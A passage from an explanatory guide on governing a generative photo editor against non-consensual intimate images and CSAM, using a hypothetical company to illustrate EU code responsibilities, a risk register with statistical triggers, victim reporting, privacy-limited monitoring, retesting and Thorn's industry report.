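The document closest to Pellworth's problem is a draft recommended practice on child safety from IEEE, the engineering association. It would cover the development, deployment and maintenance of open and closed generative models for text, images, video and audio. Thorn led the effort to set up the working group, which voted in September 2025 to send the draft to ballot. IEEE's project page lists the project as authorised but shows no approved standard. Pellworth can use the ideas, most of which are already in Thorn's own paper, but shouldn't claim to comply with an IEEE standard until IEEE has approved one.

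### Four responsibilities in the EU code

None of these documents settles who at a company should do what. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes further on this question, and providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Commitment 8, on responsibility for risk, is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers only models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second would need about 7 million hours to do that many, which would cost about $28 million at $4 an hour. Pellworth's yearly turnover is €8 million, so its model is far below the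 threshold.

Pellworth can still copy the arrangement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, lists the four responsibilities that a provider must allocate under Measure 8.1:

- **Risk oversight** means supervising how the company handles the risk. A large provider would give this to a board committee, and Pellworth gives it to one non-executive director.
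- **Risk ownership** means managing the risk from day to day, including the response to serious incidents. At Pellworth this is the job of the head of product, who decides what the editor can do.
- **Risk support and monitoring** means helping the owner and checking that the controls work. Pellworth's safety lead does this.
- **Risk assurance** means giving the board an independent view of whether the arrangements are adequate. Pellworth uses its outside tester, who reports to the director and not to the head of product.

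The head of product and the safety lead should be different people. Strict filters lose the editor customers, so the head of product has a reason to interpret ambiguous weekly figures favourably. Under the code, whoever leads support and monitoring should not also run the business activities that create the risk.

Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. For example, a safety lead needs to be able to see the logs and pay for retests. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must also protect whistleblowers, which matters if someone who notices a problem works for the person responsible for it.

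The Commission's report concentrates on Measure 8.1, where providers most need clarification. It considers the rule's ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose, and compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, which means reading a rule so that it has a practical effect. These principles could conflict for a small company. Proportionality suggests that one person may hold two of the roles, but if that person assures their own work, the assurance has no practical effect. Pellworth could reasonably combine oversight with other board duties, but it should keep assurance separate, even if that means paying an outsider.

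### A register entry for the photo editor

A risk register is a table of risks with an owner and a plan for each. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, explains how registers kept by technical teams can feed into one profile of all the risks an enterprise faces.

Pellworth begins its entry for fake nudes with two cautious assumptions. It plans for 2,000 prohibited requests a week, nearly three times the 100 a day in its earlier estimates, because a single news story could attract people who want such pictures. It also assumes that 0.5 per cent of the requests will succeed, five times its limit in testing, because real users share the prompts that work.

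| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The editor delivers an intimate picture of a real person who did not consent |
| Expected size | 2,000 requests a week × 0.5% = 10 violating pictures a week |
| Controls | Filtered training data, concept removal, run-time filters, account suspension |
| Owner | Head of product |
| Release condition | The complete service passes its test at no more than 1 violating output per 1,000 prohibited prompts, in every language and on both the website and the API, and stays within its limits on wrongful refusals |
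| Trigger for action | 20 violating pictures in a week |
| Who may suspend the editor | The safety lead or the engineer on duty, without asking the head of product |
| Who may restart it | The head of product and the safety lead together, after a successful retest |
| Who accepts the residual risk | The director responsible for oversight, for three months at a time |

Ten pictures a week is only 0.5 per cent of requests, but it adds up to 520 a year. The director has to sign for that number and might reasonably refuse. An EU authority might also doubt that such an editor "reliably" prevents prohibited output. Pellworth therefore treats 10 a week as a pessimistic forecast, not an allowance. If the weekly count is near 10 after the first month, the engineers have to reduce it to 2, the number Pellworth's test limit implies for 2,000 requests.

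The engineer on duty needs the power to suspend the editor because delay does serious harm to victims. X took about two weeks after the surge in requests to impose a content rule on Grok. If Pellworth suspends its editor by mistake, customers lose an evening's work and some will complain, but Pellworth can undo the mistake.

A trigger of 20 violations a week is good at detecting a sudden breakdown. If violations occur independently and average 10 a week, chance alone will produce 20 or more only about once in 290 weeks. The trigger is much worse at detecting a gradual decline, because if the average rises to 15, there is only a 12 per cent chance of reaching 20 in any given week. Pellworth adds a second trigger of 55 pictures in four weeks, which would detect an average of 15 a week about three times in four and give a false alarm in roughly one four-week period out of 70.

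These calculations assume that Pellworth finds every violating picture, but it will miss some. If its checks and complaints together reveal 40 per cent of violating pictures, 20 would appear in its records as eight, so the first trigger should be eight known cases. The second trigger falls to 22 known cases for the same reason. Lowering the first trigger would cause more false alarms, about one every 20 weeks if the true average is 10 violating pictures a week.

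CSAM has its own entry, separate from fake nudes, because a combined total could look low in a week with few fake nudes even if it included CSAM. One confirmed CSAM image still suspends the feature.

According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), companies should describe technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. This helps a safety lead compete for funding, but the financial figures can mislead. If Pellworth puts the yearly chance of its maximum fine, €560,000, at 5 per cent, the expected cost is €28,000. Its two safety staff cost $160,000. On those figures alone, Pellworth might save money by dismissing both, unless the chance of a fine then rose sharply. The losses of the women in the pictures do not appear in Pellworth's accounts, so the risk register has to show the number of pictures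 alongside the financial figures.

### Reports, detection and privacy

A victim is often the first to report a failure and may never have used Pellworth, so the complaint form has to work without an account. It should ask when and where the picture appeared, and accept a link or a watermark reading, so that victims don't have to send naked pictures of themselves to strangers. For suspected CSAM, the form should send people to a hotline and tell them not to upload the file.

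Pellworth can also monitor for abuse itself, but this means processing personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, it needs a legal basis, may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, and must delete the data when that purpose ends. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for people, Pellworth must assess the effects before it starts. Keeping every uploaded photograph in case it is useful later would be hard to justify, and would create a collection of private pictures that could be stolen.

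Much of the useful evidence is less intrusive than looking at users' pictures. Pellworth logs which filter fired, the score, the time and the account, and deletes the log after 90 days unless a complaint or an investigation is open. If one account uploads photographs of 12 different people in an evening and the filters block every edit, that pattern justifies suspending the account before anyone looks at a picture. The log won't reveal someone who gets past the filters on the first attempt, so Pellworth also runs a second classifier on a random sample of delivered pictures before deleting them. Two trained employees can see only the pictures it flags.

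NIST's profile also recommends assessing how exposure to such material affects the people who do this work. Pellworth has only two reviewers, so it needs a plan for when one of them can't continue.

US law requires Pellworth to report any CSAM it finds to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and to keep the reported material for a year. This is an exception to Pellworth's 90-day rule, and staff need to know about it before the first case arises.

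The report should say whether the picture is AI-generated, AI-altered or an ordinary photograph. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to using the center's label for AI-generated files. Thorn wants companies to add the prompt and model details where they have them. NIST explains that even pictures of children who don't exist can take time away from the search for real victims. An altered photograph from Pellworth's editor may show a real child whom the police can find, so it should never reach them marked simply as "AI".

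### Correction and retesting

When a victim's complaint about a picture proves correct, EU law requires Pellworth to do more than delete the picture. Pellworth also blocks the technique that produced it, searches its logs for other uses of that technique, and deals with the account responsible. It then works out why each layer of safeguards failed, adds a variant of the prompt to the next test, and tells the victim what it has done.

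Who does this is less clear when several companies are involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting in May of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The work it left for later includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Suppose a victim complains to the greeting-card shop about a picture from its card designer. The shop can close the customer's account, but only Pellworth can change the model. Their contract should therefore name a contact at each company who answers at weekends, and set a deadline for passing on complaints.

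Each correction can break something else, so every change needs testing in proportion to what it could affect. A new blocking threshold requires new tests for violations and wrongful refusals. Any change to the model's weights requires repeating the full test, including a run with the filters off. If Pellworth buys a filter from a supplier, the supplier's updates also count as changes, and the contract should require notice of them.

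Emergency rules are the only exception. Pellworth applies them immediately and measures the wrongful refusals the next day. Each rule expires after two weeks unless the safety lead renews it, because companies add emergency blocks much faster than they remove them.

### What the Thorn signatories reported

The companies that signed the Thorn principles provide a rare public record of this kind of work. Thorn's annual report covers April 2024 to April 2025 and uses the companies' own data, which Thorn did not audit. Companies could answer a survey, point to transparency reports they had already published, or both.

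According to Thorn's summary, companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed hundreds of models built to create child abuse imagery, and showed users millions of warning messages. They also filed hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected CSAM with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, though these include material unrelated to AI.

Thorn concludes that safety by design is effective when companies apply it with "intention and rigor". That may be true, but the totals of blocked attempts can't establish it, because they rise both when filters improve and when more people try to make abuse material. Nobody can tell which happened without the number of attempts that succeeded.

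Google found CSAM in training datasets while preparing them in 2025, before any model trained on them, and reported it. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, checked all its data and found none, which is plausible for footage the studios supply under contract. Mistral AI also says it checked all its data, but chose not to disclose how accurate its classifiers are.

Anthropic was still setting up hash matching. It had begun to screen images from the web with a general adult-content filter, which can miss CSAM. This gap was less urgent than it would be at Pellworth because Anthropic trained no image-generating models in that period.

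Thorn compared a company's actions with its promises only if the company agreed. It found no gap between the two on training data at Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, but Civitai and Invoke don't train their own models, so they had no datasets to clean. That part of the report has no comparison for Google, Meta or Anthropic, which a reader could easily mistake for a good result.

Thorn found several gaps across the industry. Too few companies had a plan for models that combine innocent pictures of children with adult sexual content. Open-source releases almost never carried a durable signal of where a picture came from. Model hosts and search engines didn't consistently check uploads or remove nudifying tools from results, and Thorn saw no meaningful safeguards against people using AI coding tools to build new ones. Most of these gaps are outside any single company's product, so an annual report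 about that product is unlikely to reveal them.

### When paperwork replaces prevention

Pellworth needs dated records to prove that it assessed risks early, but writing them takes time. If each of NIST's 200 or so suggested actions took half a day to document, the work would keep one of Pellworth's two safety staff from testing the editor for about 100 working days.

A company can also rely on a platform's public statement instead of checking the data itself. Meta told Thorn that it filters its research datasets for CSAM, except those that people have fully reviewed and those from platforms with evidence of standard protections. That evidence can include a public statement that the platform looks for CSAM and removes it. Many platforms that say this do it well, but some of the abuse images in LAION-5B came from mainstream social media. Meta could easily compare hashes for the datasets it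 exempts on this basis too.

Poor management of content risk usually shows in an organisation's records. One sign is a risk register that lists "content filter" as a control but gives no violation rate and no date for the last test. Another is a risk rating that stays the same after a major new feature is introduced, or a report that omits the feature, as X's report did with Grok.

A fall in the weekly violation count deserves as much scrutiny as a rise. If Pellworth halves its random checks, it will find fewer violating pictures even though the editor is no safer. The register should therefore show how many pictures Pellworth checked beside how many violations it found. Changes to a trigger deserve the same scrutiny. Pellworth may have good reasons to raise a trigger from 20 to 30, but it should not do so in the week after the count reached 24.

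A company that has held 40 release meetings without delaying a release may have excellent engineers, or its thresholds may be too loose to stop a launch. The minutes should show which, because a real decision leaves evidence such as failed tests, disagreements and postponed release dates.

NIST suggests measuring the rate at which a company carries out the recommendations from its security checks and incidents, a measure that works equally well for content. If Pellworth's reviews produced 30 recommendations in a year and its engineers completed 6, its problem is a failure to act on recommendations rather than a lack of documents.

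Every quarter, Pellworth's outside tester picks five complaints at random and checks the records for when each one arrived, who decided what to do, how the editor was changed and the result of the retest. The tester then tries each original technique again. The results, including any technique that still works, go to the director responsible for oversight.
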